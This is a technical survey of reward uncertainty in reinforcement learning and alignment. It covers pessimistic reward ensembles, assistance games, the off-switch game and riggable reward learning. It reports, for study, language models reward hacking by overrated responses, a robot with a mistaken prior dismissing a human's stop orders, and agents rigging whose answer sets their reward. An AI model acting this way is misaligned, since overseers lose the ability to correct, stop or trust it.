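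BROIL solves a linear programme, which requires a finite set of states and known transition probabilities. Javed and colleagues removed both requirements in 2021 with PG-BROIL, which adjusts a policy gradually from experience. In each round, the agent runs its current policy and scores the resulting trajectories under every sampled reward function. It then makes the better actions more likely, giving extra weight to the reward functions under which the policy currently does worst.

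One test included a region with a mean bonus of 5 but a 5 per cent chance of a penalty of 500. The agent crossed the region when λ was high and went around it when λ was low. In another test, a simulated robot had to learn from three comparisons between demonstrations to collect rubbish and keep out of a grey border. It collected an average of 8.4 pieces per episode, compared with 1.6 for an agent that maximised the mean reward under the same kind of posterior and 3.4 for the best competing method.

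The cautious agent was able to beat the one that maximised the mean because the mean-reward policy is best only on average over the posterior, and this test had a single true reward function. After three comparisons, the posterior mean reward for time in the white area was about as high as for picking up rubbish, which was wrong. Many of the sampled functions gave the white area zero or negative reward, so a cautious agent couldn't rely on loitering there. Caution need not always help in this way. Javed and colleagues also reported results for the best λ they had tried, and found that values close to zero could make training unstable.

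### Ensembles of reward models

Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. They also penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point. If training continues long enough, the score may keep rising while the responses get worse, because the language model has learned to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

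An ensemble of reward models, as described earlier, can serve as a rough distribution over rewards. Coste and colleagues tried three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are special cases or approximations of one formula,

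score = −τ log(average of exp(−rᵢ/τ)),

where rᵢ is the score from model i. One can derive it by imagining an adversary who shifts probability towards low scores but pays a price for doing so. When the price τ is high, the adversary changes little and the result is the mean. As τ approaches zero, the result becomes the minimum. If the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, the formula is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ.

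Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 1 and the other two give it 0. The mean is 0.80. The formula gives 0.70 at τ = 1 and 0.16 at τ = 0.1, so at the lower value the language model would do better to give a plain response that all ten models score 0.6. The variance rule gives nearly the same answer as the formula at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.1 it gives −0.09, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for typical ensembles of three to ten models, because the finer shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from so few scores. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71 per cent with five models.

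None of these rules helps with mistakes the models share. If all ten models give a bad response a score of 1, the formula also gives 1, whatever τ is.

Hahami and colleagues report no new experiments, but cite some from 2023 and 2024. They say that Coste and colleagues found that the two pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions, but also found that models in an ensemble can make the same errors, and that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike. Ensembles therefore seem to reduce over-optimisation without eliminating it.

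*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this idea to choosing among finished responses. The language model writes N responses, and the program returns the one with the highest reward score after subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends it to language models trained directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reward such a model implies for a response depends on how much more likely training has made that response. The method uses an ensemble of models trained on different parts of the data and takes the lowest of their implied rewards.

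It isn't obvious that uncertainty should lower the score. By the mean-reward result, an accurate posterior would justify maximising the mean, however strongly the language model was optimised for high scores. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version of their formula, with the signs reversed, in which uncertainty raises the score. The best argument for pessimism is that an ensemble is not an accurate posterior, particularly for responses unlike anything in its training data, and optimisation tends to find such responses.

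### Learning from rewards along the way

An agent that sees its rewards as it acts can use them to learn which reward function is true. This doesn't help on the three-exit grid, where the agent can't leave an exit after entering it. So suppose the agent starts again at S each day and counts every day's normalised return equally.

With the same rewards as before, a learning agent should try exit B on the first day. If B gives a reward, the agent goes back every day for 0.9, and if not, it goes to A for 0.5. From the second day on, it receives 0.74 a day on average, compared with 0.50 for always going to A. This plan is Bayes-optimal, and it counts the value of information as well as the immediate reward. Even if B had only a 10 per cent chance of giving a reward, trying it once would be worthwhile if the agent had at least 12 days. On average, the agent would receive 0.41 less than from A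 on the first day and 0.04 more on each later day.

An agent that maximises only the current mean can miss this. If B is rewarding with probability 0.5, its mean value is 0.45, so the agent goes to A every day and never learns whether B is rewarding.

Computing the Bayes-optimal plan is usually infeasible in larger problems, because it requires planning for everything the agent might learn. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is much simpler. Each day the agent draws one reward function from its posterior, follows the best policy for that function, and updates the posterior with what it sees. When B has a 60 per cent chance of being the more rewarding option, the agent goes to B on the first day with probability 0.6. If it goes to A instead, it draws again the next day. Over any number of days, it loses at most 0.36 in reward on average compared with an agent that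 knew the true reward function from the start, while the Bayes-optimal plan loses 0.20.

Thompson sampling makes sense only when the agent can learn. If the agent had just one day, acting on a single draw would earn 0.524 on average, less than the 0.54 from going straight to B. Thompson sampling is also unsuitable for an environment like Lavaland, where one experiment may destroy the robot, so it would be better to ask someone first.

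*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) adapts the method to agents that never see a numerical reward. In each episode the agent produces two trajectories and learns only which one a person prefers. The posterior is over action-value functions, from which the agent can calculate rewards, as in ValueWalk. Feng and Fu prove that total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, times factors that depend on the complexity of the problem. With a hundred times as many episodes, the bound on regret per episode therefore falls to a tenth. The proof assumes that the true action-value function is among the candidates and that the formula for people's preferences is correct. The paper doesn't test the method on people.

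### Several attempts and a mixed policy

Sometimes an agent can make several attempts and keep the best one, as when a language model writes several answers and a user picks one. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, propose an objective for this situation, called Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA). It draws a reward function R from the distribution and n actions independently from the policy, and its main version maximises

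E[max(R(Y₁), …, R(Yₙ))],

where Y₁ to Yₙ are the actions.

Suppose there are m equally likely reward functions, each of which gives a different action a reward of 1 and all others 0. If a policy has probability pᵢ of choosing the action that function i rewards, at least one of n attempts succeeds under that function with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. When n is at least 2, raising pᵢ helps less the larger it already is, so moving probability from more likely actions to less likely ones improves the average success rate until all are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the only optimal policy in this case gives each of the m actions probability 1/m. With two reward functions and two attempts, an even mixture succeeds 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for always choosing the same action. With a single attempt, every mixture of the two actions does equally well.

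If some reward functions are more likely than others, the policy favours the actions they reward and may never choose the actions rewarded by the least likely functions. With two attempts and three reward functions of probability 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, it chooses the first function's action 84 per cent of the time, the second's 16 per cent of the time and the third's never. A bonus for randomness, a common alternative for encouraging variety, makes an agent sometimes choose every action, including those that are bad under every reward function.

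In the running example with two attempts, the best policy under ROSA goes to A 45 per cent of the time and to B 55 per cent. The better of two independent attempts is then worth 0.63 on average. Sending one attempt to each exit would be worth 0.74, but the objective draws every attempt from the same policy, so both attempts sometimes go to the same exit. If nobody can tell afterwards which attempt was better, the mixture earns only 0.522 per attempt, less than the 0.54 from always choosing B. The claim by GX-Chen and colleagues that their method gives diversity without sacrificing expected reward holds when the rewarded actions are equally good on average, as in their uniform case, but not in this example.

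The policy is trained by crediting each attempt with the amount by which the best score would fall without it. If one attempt goes to A and the other to B, the attempt at B gets a credit of 0.4 when B gives a reward, and the attempt at A gets 0.5 when B doesn't. Duplicate attempts get no credit. Koyamada and colleagues had already noticed in 2022 that an objective of this form can make a random policy optimal, but they used it to improve exploration.

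GX-Chen and colleagues also tested ROSA on language models. In one experiment, four reward functions accepted correct answers to mathematics problems, each within a different range of lengths. Standard training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and was just as accurate.

Another experiment compared ROSA with pessimistic ensembles. The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on mathematics problems scored by eight judges, of which six, three or one had the right answer. ROSA handled the wrong judges better than standard training did, and better than pessimistic ensembles that used either the minimum score or the mean minus the standard deviation. The models trained with ROSA were also more likely to solve problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition outside the training data, at least once in several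 attempts.

This is useful evidence against applying pessimism mechanically, but the test put the pessimistic rules at a particular disadvantage. Each judge gave an answer 1 if it matched the judge's own and 0 otherwise, so a single wrong judge made every answer's minimum score zero, leaving no differences to learn from. When three of the eight judges were right, the mean minus the standard deviation gave a correct answer about −0.11, lower than the zero it gave an answer that no judge accepted. Learned reward models usually give graded scores and agree on many responses, so pessimism could do considerably better with them.

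## Value learning: when to ask and when to defer

An agent that is unsure what people want can often learn more before it commits to an action. In value learning, as in Dewey's 2011 proposal, the agent acts on a probability distribution over what people want, which narrows as evidence comes in. The agent has to decide whether a question is worth asking and whether to let a person overrule it. Both decisions depend on how much it can expect to learn.

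### The value of information

The value of information is the improvement in return that an agent can expect from a piece of evidence. For a question q,

VOI(q) = E[max over π of E[V(π) | answer]] − max over π of E[V(π)],

where V(π) is the value of policy π under the true reward function. The first term is for an agent that hears the answer before choosing its policy, and the second is for one that chooses without it. If the answer is free, the difference can't be negative, because the agent can always ignore what it hears.

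Suppose someone closes exit B on the three-exit grid after a perfect demonstrator has gone there. Under the posterior worked out earlier, exits A and C have the same average normalised value, so an agent that chooses now gets 0.3375 on average either way. For a given b, the two values are independent and uniform between 0 and 0.9b, so the larger averages two-thirds of the range, or 0.6b. Since b has a mean of 0.75, an agent that knows which exit is better gets 0.45 on average. This knowledge therefore adds an average of 0.1125 in normalised value, or about 1.01 in discounted return.

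The agent can compare this with the value it loses by waiting for an answer. Each step it waits at S multiplies its eventual value by 0.9. It would get 0.3645 on average if the answer took two steps and 0.328 if it took three, so it should ask if it expects the answer within two steps, but not if it expects to wait three.

A question is worth less when the answer is unreliable. If the person names the wrong exit with a probability e that doesn't depend on how much the exits differ, the question is worth 0.1125 − 0.225e, which is 0.0675 when one answer in five is wrong and zero when half are.

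A question has value only if some answer would change the agent's policy. With exit B open, asking about A and C is worthless because the agent will go to B anyway. With B closed, learning the exact value of b is also worthless, since a high b raises the estimates for A and C equally. Learning the exact value of a is worth 0.078, less than the 0.1125 from learning whether A or C is better.

### Choosing a question from samples

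An agent can compare possible questions by drawing many reward functions from its posterior and predicting how the person would answer under each.

The simplest rule is to ask where the predicted answers disagree most, as measured by the entropy of the answer. A more careful rule maximises the expected information about the reward,

I(answer; r) = H(answer) − E[H(answer | r)].

The second term removes the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew the reward function r. An agent can also choose the question that it expects to reduce regret the most. For each possible answer, it reweights the samples, finds the best policy for the new mean reward, and calculates that policy's expected regret. The average fall in regret equals the value of information, because asking doesn't change how much reward the best policy for each sampled function would earn.

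These rules can rank questions quite differently. Here are four questions for the grid with B closed, assuming the person answers truthfully and picks at random between identical options.

| Question | Entropy of answer (bits) | Information about reward (bits) | Expected fall in regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two identical trips to A do you prefer? | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Is b above 0.79? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
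| Is a above 0.45? | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.070 |
| Would you rather go to A or C? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.1125 |

An agent that looks only for disagreement may ask the first question forever. Maximising information avoids this, but the agent may still ask about b. The answer would be useful to a scientist studying someone's preferences, but not to a robot that has to pick an exit. Minimising regret leads the robot to ask the right question, but it usually takes more computation because the agent has to find a new policy for every possible answer to every question.

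### Experiments with active learning

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) extends inverse reward design, described in the previous section, which treats a designer's stated reward as evidence about the true one. The active version shows the designer a small set of candidate reward functions and asks which would lead to the best behaviour in the training environment.

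Their example is a flight-booking assistant. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her stated reward makes the assistant correctly pick a $7 non-stop flight in training, but the assistant can't tell from this whether she minds flying overnight. It therefore asks her to choose between two reward functions that ignore stops. One would make it book an overnight flight for $6, and the other a daytime flight for $8. Neither flight is the best available, but her choice of the $8 one shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

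Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on flight booking and on a 10×10 grid with hot and cold objects. The agents started with a million possible reward functions and asked 20 questions. They chose the questions they expected to be most informative, building the set of options for each question by adding one candidate at a time. With 100 candidates and sets of five, this takes about 500 evaluations, while checking every possible set would take 75 million. It worked as well as taking the best of 10,000 random sets. The agents had much lower regret in new environments than agents that asked random questions or used ordinary inverse reward design.

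In the experiments, the agent also became falsely confident when it assumed a linear reward but the true reward was quadratic. Its posterior narrowed while its regret stayed high. All the answers came from simulated people who made mistakes exactly as the agent expected, so the results don't show how well real designers would answer.

The method also cannot learn about something missing from the training environment, such as the lava in Lavaland. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) addresses this by proposing new environments to the designer that should reveal the most about the reward. It plans only one environment ahead to keep the computation manageable.

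An agent can also choose the states in which it watches a demonstrator. Lopes and colleagues introduced this approach, called active inverse reinforcement learning, in 2009. Their learner watches in the state where it is most uncertain about the demonstrator's action probabilities. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows how this can waste effort. In one state, for example, the learner may know that one action has a reward of either 5 or 7 and the other has a reward of 1. It is uncertain about the demonstrator's exact action probabilities, but it already knows which action is better. The learner may still watch in this state instead of one where it doesn't know which action is better.

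In 2023, Kweon and colleagues proposed that learners that watch whole trajectories should favour starting points from which the demonstrator's actions are hardest to predict. The PAC researchers tested this rule in a gridworld with a jail cell that nobody can leave. Every action in jail is equally good, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses among them at random. The learner using the rule asked for a demonstration from the jail every time and learned nothing useful. Learners that maximised information about the reward or about their own regret found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

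The next experiment used a 10×10 grid with random rewards and only two possible starting cells. The best learner sought information about whether its current policy was making serious mistakes, giving more weight to states it expected to visit. Each query revealed one action, and this learner reached zero regret by the 50th query. Learners that sought information about the whole reward function did worse. On an 8×8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, the two approaches performed similarly, presumably because most of the reward function mattered.

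The same work proves that a learner can reach a policy whose regret is below a chosen limit with high probability, even if the demonstrator makes mistakes. But the bound on the number of queries this takes is extremely loose. It is about 1.5 trillion for 100 cells, four moves, β = 4, γ = 0.9, a regret limit of 0.1 and a 10 per cent chance of failure.

In the most recent experiments, Bajgar and colleagues used QVIRL, their fast approximate method for Bayesian IRL, to choose which demonstrations to request. On random 8×8 grids, the learner could request up to 30 five-step demonstrations. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, the slower sampling method, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten requests. AVRIL's plateau is expected given its overconfidence, since a learner that underestimates its uncertainty can't identify which demonstrations it still needs.

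QVIRL was also tested in the Lunar Lander simulator, where ValueWalk would be too slow. It started with one expert trajectory, then repeatedly chose one of 100 starting states and received a ten-step demonstration from there. Over ten runs, it did substantially better than a learner that chose states at random, whether it chose them to gain information about the reward or to reduce the risk of high regret. In separate gridworld tests with few demonstrations, QVIRL did better when it assumed a less rational demonstrator than the real one. An active learner also starts with few demonstrations, so it probably should not give too much weight to the first ones.

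### Assistance games

An assistance game treats the person as a second player, whereas so far the person has only answered questions or demonstrated a task. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the game by a set of states, a set of actions for each player, transition probabilities, a discount factor and a reward function with unknown parameters θ. At the start, θ is drawn at random and only the human sees it. Both players then act in the same environment and receive the same reward. Fern and colleagues published the idea in 2014 as "hidden-goal MDPs", and Hadfield-Menell and others in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

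Because the human also wants the robot to succeed, she may act differently from someone working alone. Suppose her reward function on the three-exit grid is (0.5, 0.9, 0.2), and the robot will do the task every day after today with B closed. If she goes to B today, she gets 0.81 but teaches the robot nothing about A and C. If she goes to A, she gets 0.31 less, but the robot learns to choose A over C, provided it understands that she is teaching. A is worth 0.50 a day and C only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 because of the detour, so a robot that guessed between them would average 0.34. Teaching it therefore gains 0.16 a day, and after two days the total gain of 0.32 slightly exceeds the 0.31 she gave up.

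Finding good strategies for both players at once is difficult, so researchers often fix a model of the human and look for the assistant's best response. Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that this turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single-agent problem in which part of the state, here θ, is hidden. The assistant no longer needs a separate rule for when to ask questions, because the best plan already includes any question worth asking.

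### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues use a small assistance game to study whether a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth u to the human. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let her either allow it or press the off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a game of incomplete information, in which Nature draws u and only the human learns it.

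If the human is rational, she allows the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative. Letting her decide is then worth E[max(u, 0)] to the robot. Choosing for itself is worth max(E[u], 0), which can't be larger. For example, suppose u is 0.5 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Letting the human decide is worth 0.4, because she stops the action when u is −1.

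The difference equals the value of the information in her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it is positive whenever the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative. For Gaussian beliefs, it grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as the expected value of u moves away from zero. A robot that is almost sure its action is good still gains from deferring to a rational human, but only a little.

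Deferring to her helps only because her choice depends on u. If she pressed the switch at random, the expected value of deferring would be a weighted average of the action's expected value and zero, which can't be better than the robot's own best choice. The robot would then have no reason to preserve its off switch.

People are neither perfectly rational nor random. The table shows the same example with a human who follows the Boltzmann model.

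| Human's rationality | Value of letting her decide | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (random) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| β = 1 | 0.195 | 0.20 |
| β = 5 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Perfectly rational | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The robot lets the human decide at β = 5 but bypasses her at β = 1. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes the human can make before it stops deferring to her. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability 0.99, and the human errs at a fixed rate, the robot will defer only if that rate is below 2 per cent.

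A robot should sometimes bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a robot with a mistaken belief about the action's utility, u, could use the same reasoning to justify bypassing the human.

### When the true reward is missing from the prior

Ryan Carey argued in 2018 that a robot may resist shutdown because its designers gave it the wrong prior or set of possible reward functions. In the simplest case, they gave the true reward function zero probability. Suppose the robot thinks u is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.2, when it is really −1, and expects the human to be Boltzmann-rational with β = 5. The robot calculates that acting is worth 0.35 and letting her decide is worth 0.30, so it acts. If she orders it to stop, the robot concludes that u is probably 0.2 and that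 she has made a mistake. Further orders bring its estimate closer to 0.2 but never below it.

One reply is to use a wider prior that gives every plausible value of u some probability. With a rational human, any positive probability on −1 would make the robot defer. With a human who errs, that probability would have to be above about 4.4 per cent in this example. A robot that started at 1 per cent would ignore her first order to stop but obey a second one, assuming her mistakes were independent. A wider prior helps, but designers can't include possibilities they haven't thought of, and the robot may not have time to get enough evidence.

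Carey suggested looking for systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small part that engineers have checked carefully. The robot would then stop even if its beliefs about human values were wrong. This seems the better safeguard for emergencies, when the designers are most likely to have made a mistake. However, it gives up one attraction of the off-switch game, in which the robot defers because it thinks deferring is best.

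Deference may also disappear when nothing has gone wrong. As the robot learns what people want, its uncertainty about u shrinks, and so does its reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knows what people want may still need an off switch, because the human may know something about the world that the robot doesn't. For example, a robot could know exactly how much its owner values a clean floor but not know that someone is asleep in the next room. It would still have a reason to let her stop it, as long as it realised it might be missing such facts.

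### An assistant for building houses

AssistanceZero shows that an assistant can handle this kind of uncertainty in a much larger environment. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The human sees a plan of a house, and the assistant has to help without seeing it. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. Each correct change to a block earns a reward of 1, and each incorrect change earns −1.

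Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant had to learn both what the human wanted and how to help from one noisy reward, and it mostly learned to do nothing. When they replaced the shared reward with one based only on the assistant's own actions, it became slightly more active. They warn that this change could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the human from working so that it can do the work itself.

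In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the hidden plan and the human's next moves, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions. The researchers tested the assistant with a simulated human on 1,000 houses.

| Assistant | House completed | Human building actions | Assistant's share of house |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
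| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant also needed a realistic model of the human. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with recordings of five people building houses. Models trained to maximise reward were much too fast, completing at least 99 per cent of a house in ten minutes, while the people completed 80 per cent. These models also predicted people's actions poorly, even though one was close to Boltzmann-rational. The best model combined imitation of the recordings with some planning. Boltzmann models may be adequate on small grids, but this result is a reason for caution elsewhere.

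Finally, the researchers tested the assistant with real people. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. With its help, they needed significantly fewer building actions than when they worked alone. If someone removed a misplaced block, the assistant often removed similar ones elsewhere, treating the correction as evidence about the plan, much as the robot in the off-switch game treats a press of the switch. But the assistant could only move, wait, and place or break blocks, and it had no off switch, so the study didn't test whether it would ask useful questions in words or disable a switch.

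### When the agent can steer what it learns

If asking takes no time or resources and only reveals what people want, the answer can't reduce an agent's expected return. But if asking can change the reward function that the agent ends up with, the agent may prefer some answers to others and try to get them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. The paper defines a learning process as a rule that gives a probability distribution over reward functions for every complete history h of actions and observations.

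A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the environment μ that the agent can discover but not change. Formally, there must be a fixed distribution P(R | μ) such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over all possible environments. A process is unriggable if the agent's policy has no effect on the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by how likely the agent is to end up with each. Otherwise it is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't always hold.

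Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one-half whoever the child asks. But the child can still influence the outcome when the parents disagree. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask.

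In the 4×3 gridworld version of the example, the agent starts with a pile of money directly above it and a stethoscope directly below. The father is one square to the left and the mother two squares to the right. The banker reward function gives 10 for the money, the doctor reward function gives 1 for the stethoscope, and each step subtracts 0.1 under both. An agent that hasn't asked anyone gives each function a weight of one half.

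The researchers compared this standard agent with one whose reward function is fixed as whatever the mother would say if asked. They treated the mother's answer as correct when calculating true returns.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Return it expects | Its true return | Return of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
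| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin flips | Asks the father, then obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Same answer, unknown to the agent | Asks the father, then obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but it still walks over to hear her answer because only that makes the banker reward count in full. Going straight to the money would be better under both reward functions. In the second row, the agent avoids a question whose answer it already knows because hearing the answer would bind it. A Bayesian learner with a fixed reward to discover would have no reason to do either.

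The third row shows that an unriggable process isn't necessarily safe. The agent asks the father because he is closer, although he may disagree with the mother. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a chess program that can swap its goal before a coin toss decides its colour. Its goal is to win with whichever colour it gets, unless it swaps, in which case its goal is to lose. Either way, its goal is equally likely to be a White win or a Black win, so the process is unriggable, but the program prefers to swap because losing on purpose is easier.

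The second agent in the table uses their remedy, which can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy and define the reward as whatever the agent would have learned by following it. For example, they could tell the agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from this about what the person would have written. Someone still has to choose the default, and if the researchers had chosen a visit to the father instead, his answer would have counted as correct in the table.

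An assistance game avoids the problem in theory, because Nature draws θ before either player acts and the assistant can't change it. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, in which a model can earn a high score by fooling the people who rate it. But real preferences may change as people talk to an assistant. A designer who models them as fixed has to decide which version to use, just as Armstrong and colleagues had to decide which parent was right.

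Making a learning process unriggable also conflicts with keeping AI systems correctable. Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers can either set the rules permanently in advance or give the agent a reason to influence later repairs. The paper leaves open whether a process could be almost unriggable and still easy to modify.

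## Diagnosing an agent from its policy

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an agent is maximising some reward function and tries to infer which one. An observer who has only the agent's policy and a model of its environment may want to check that assumption first. Every policy is optimal for some reward function, so finding one that fits isn't enough. The observer can learn more by asking how much better optimisation explains the policy than chance does.

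### The coherence ratio

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of generating a policy. One is to draw a reward function and find an optimal policy for it, choosing at random if several tie. The other is to pick a random action in every state. The coherence ratio of a policy π is

C(π) = P(π | optimising a sampled reward) / P(π | random actions).

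A ratio above 1 means that optimisation is likelier than chance to produce the policy.

On the three-exit grid, random choice produces each of the nine policies with probability 1/9. Suppose the exit rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Left is optimal at S in 40 per cent of draws, and B and C are equally likely to be the better choice at J. The policy "go left, but enter B if at J" is optimal with probability 0.20, which gives a ratio of 0.20 × 9 = 1.8. "Go right and enter B" is optimal with probability 0.30 and has a ratio of 2.7. The same figures apply with C in place of B. The other five policies wait at S, at J or at both, which is never optimal when all the exits have positive rewards, so their ratio is zero.

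Other priors give different ratios for the same policies.

| Policy | Uniform on [0, 1] | Uniform on [−1, 1] | One rewarded exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left; enter B (or C) at J | 1.8 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Right; enter B (or C) at J | 2.7 | 2.53 | 3 |
| Left; wait at J | 0 | 1.13 | 1 |
| Right; wait at J | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Wait at S; wait at J | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Wait at S; enter B (or C) at J | 0 | 0 | 0 |

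The policy "go left, but enter B if at J" is evidence of optimisation under the first prior and weak evidence against it under the second. When rewards can be negative, many of the reward functions that favour A also make it best to avoid both B and C. With one rewarded exit, an observer learns nothing from seeing the agent go left, because an agent that wants A can do anything at J.

These figures also assume that the observer knows the whole policy. Someone who only sees the agent walk to A does not know what it would have done at J. Optimisation produces that path 40 per cent of the time and random policies produce it a third of the time, so the ratio is only 1.2.

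Even a high ratio doesn't make it probable that an agent is an optimiser. If one agent in a hundred optimises and the rest act at random, a ratio of 2.7 raises the probability from 1 per cent to just under 3 per cent.

In larger environments, nobody can find the ratio by counting. With ten states and four actions there are about a million policies, and a typical one would come up only about once in a million draws. Xu and Rivera train a classifier instead. They generate half of the training policies by optimising sampled rewards and the other half by choosing random actions. The classifier then estimates the probability p that a policy came from optimisation. By Bayes' rule,

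p = ½P(π | optimising) / (½P(π | optimising) + ½P(π | random)).

The halves cancel, and dividing p by 1 − p leaves

p/(1 − p) = P(π | optimising) / P(π | random) = C(π).

For the policy with a ratio of 1.8, a perfect classifier would return p = 0.64. When p is close to 1, a small change in p changes the ratio greatly, since p = 0.99 gives a ratio of 99 and p = 0.999 gives 999. A classifier can therefore label almost every policy correctly and still estimate the ratio badly.

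### Ten thousand random environments

Xu and Rivera tested the method on 10,000 randomly generated MDPs with ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9. Every move succeeded, and every state had a self-loop, an action that keeps the agent where it is. They solved half of the MDPs using the sparse-transition prior described earlier, and gave the other half random policies. They did not give the classifier the rewards.

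The best predictor was how often the policy took a self-loop. The next best was the number of out-arrows, or available moves, from the states the policy reaches, followed by the number of steps before the policy starts repeating a cycle. Optimal policies took fewer self-loops and reached states with more out-arrows. Combining these features raised accuracy by only one to four percentage points, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression, which simply uses a weighted sum of the features.

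If each of the ten states has exactly one self-loop, a random policy takes it in 2.5 of them on average. An optimal policy takes a self-loop only where repeating that transition forever is worth more than anything the agent could get by moving on. On the three-exit grid, waiting at S or J is a self-loop. Under the uniform [0, 1] prior, whether a policy waits at either state is enough to separate the five policies with a ratio of zero from the other four.

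Xu and Rivera point out that Turner and colleagues' work on POWER would also predict few self-loops and many out-arrows, which gives the measure some support. But the experimenters had put a self-loop in every state, so the classifier had an unusually convenient feature to use.

The ratio was much less informative in environments without this structure. In another test, every action could lead to any state, with random probabilities. The most common optimal policy came up only one to three times across 10,000 sampled reward functions, even when the rewards were made sparser. Optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so a classifier had little to detect. Random deterministic environments without guaranteed self-loops gave a similar but slightly weaker result.

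The test couldn't rule out a few exceptions, because if those environments also had about a million policies, a policy with a ratio of 100 would turn up only about once in 10,000 draws. But the general pattern makes sense. When every action gives the agent roughly the same access to every state, there are no dead ends to avoid or junctions to prefer. Each policy is then optimal for about as many reward functions as any other, so even a perfect optimiser could have a ratio near 1.

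### Longer training lowers the score

A follow-up experiment in 2024 used Taxi, a small game in which the agent has to pick up a passenger and drive to the right destination. The experimenters used Q-learning, which estimates action values by trial and error, to train 50 policies on random rewards available only at the end of an episode and 50 on random rewards for every transition. Each policy trained for 1,000 episodes. The classifier had to tell the two groups apart, so its score measured how much a policy resembled one trained on a sparse objective rather than a dense one.

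After some trial and error with the settings, the classifiers could do this well. The experimenters then tested them on policies from outside the two groups. Agents trained for 20,000 episodes on the game's normal reward scored high, as expected, and so did agents that also searched ahead before each move. When the experimenters changed 70 to 80 actions in some of the trained policies, so that the taxi got stuck in loops, those policies scored lower.

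However, when the experimenters scored agents at different stages of training on the normal reward, the scores began to fall after about 10,000 episodes. Further practice at a task shouldn't make an agent less directed towards it, so the classifier was probably responding to something else. Its training examples were all policies trained for 1,000 episodes. These presumably still contained many arbitrary actions in states the agent had seldom visited, and a classifier could easily come to rely on those actions.

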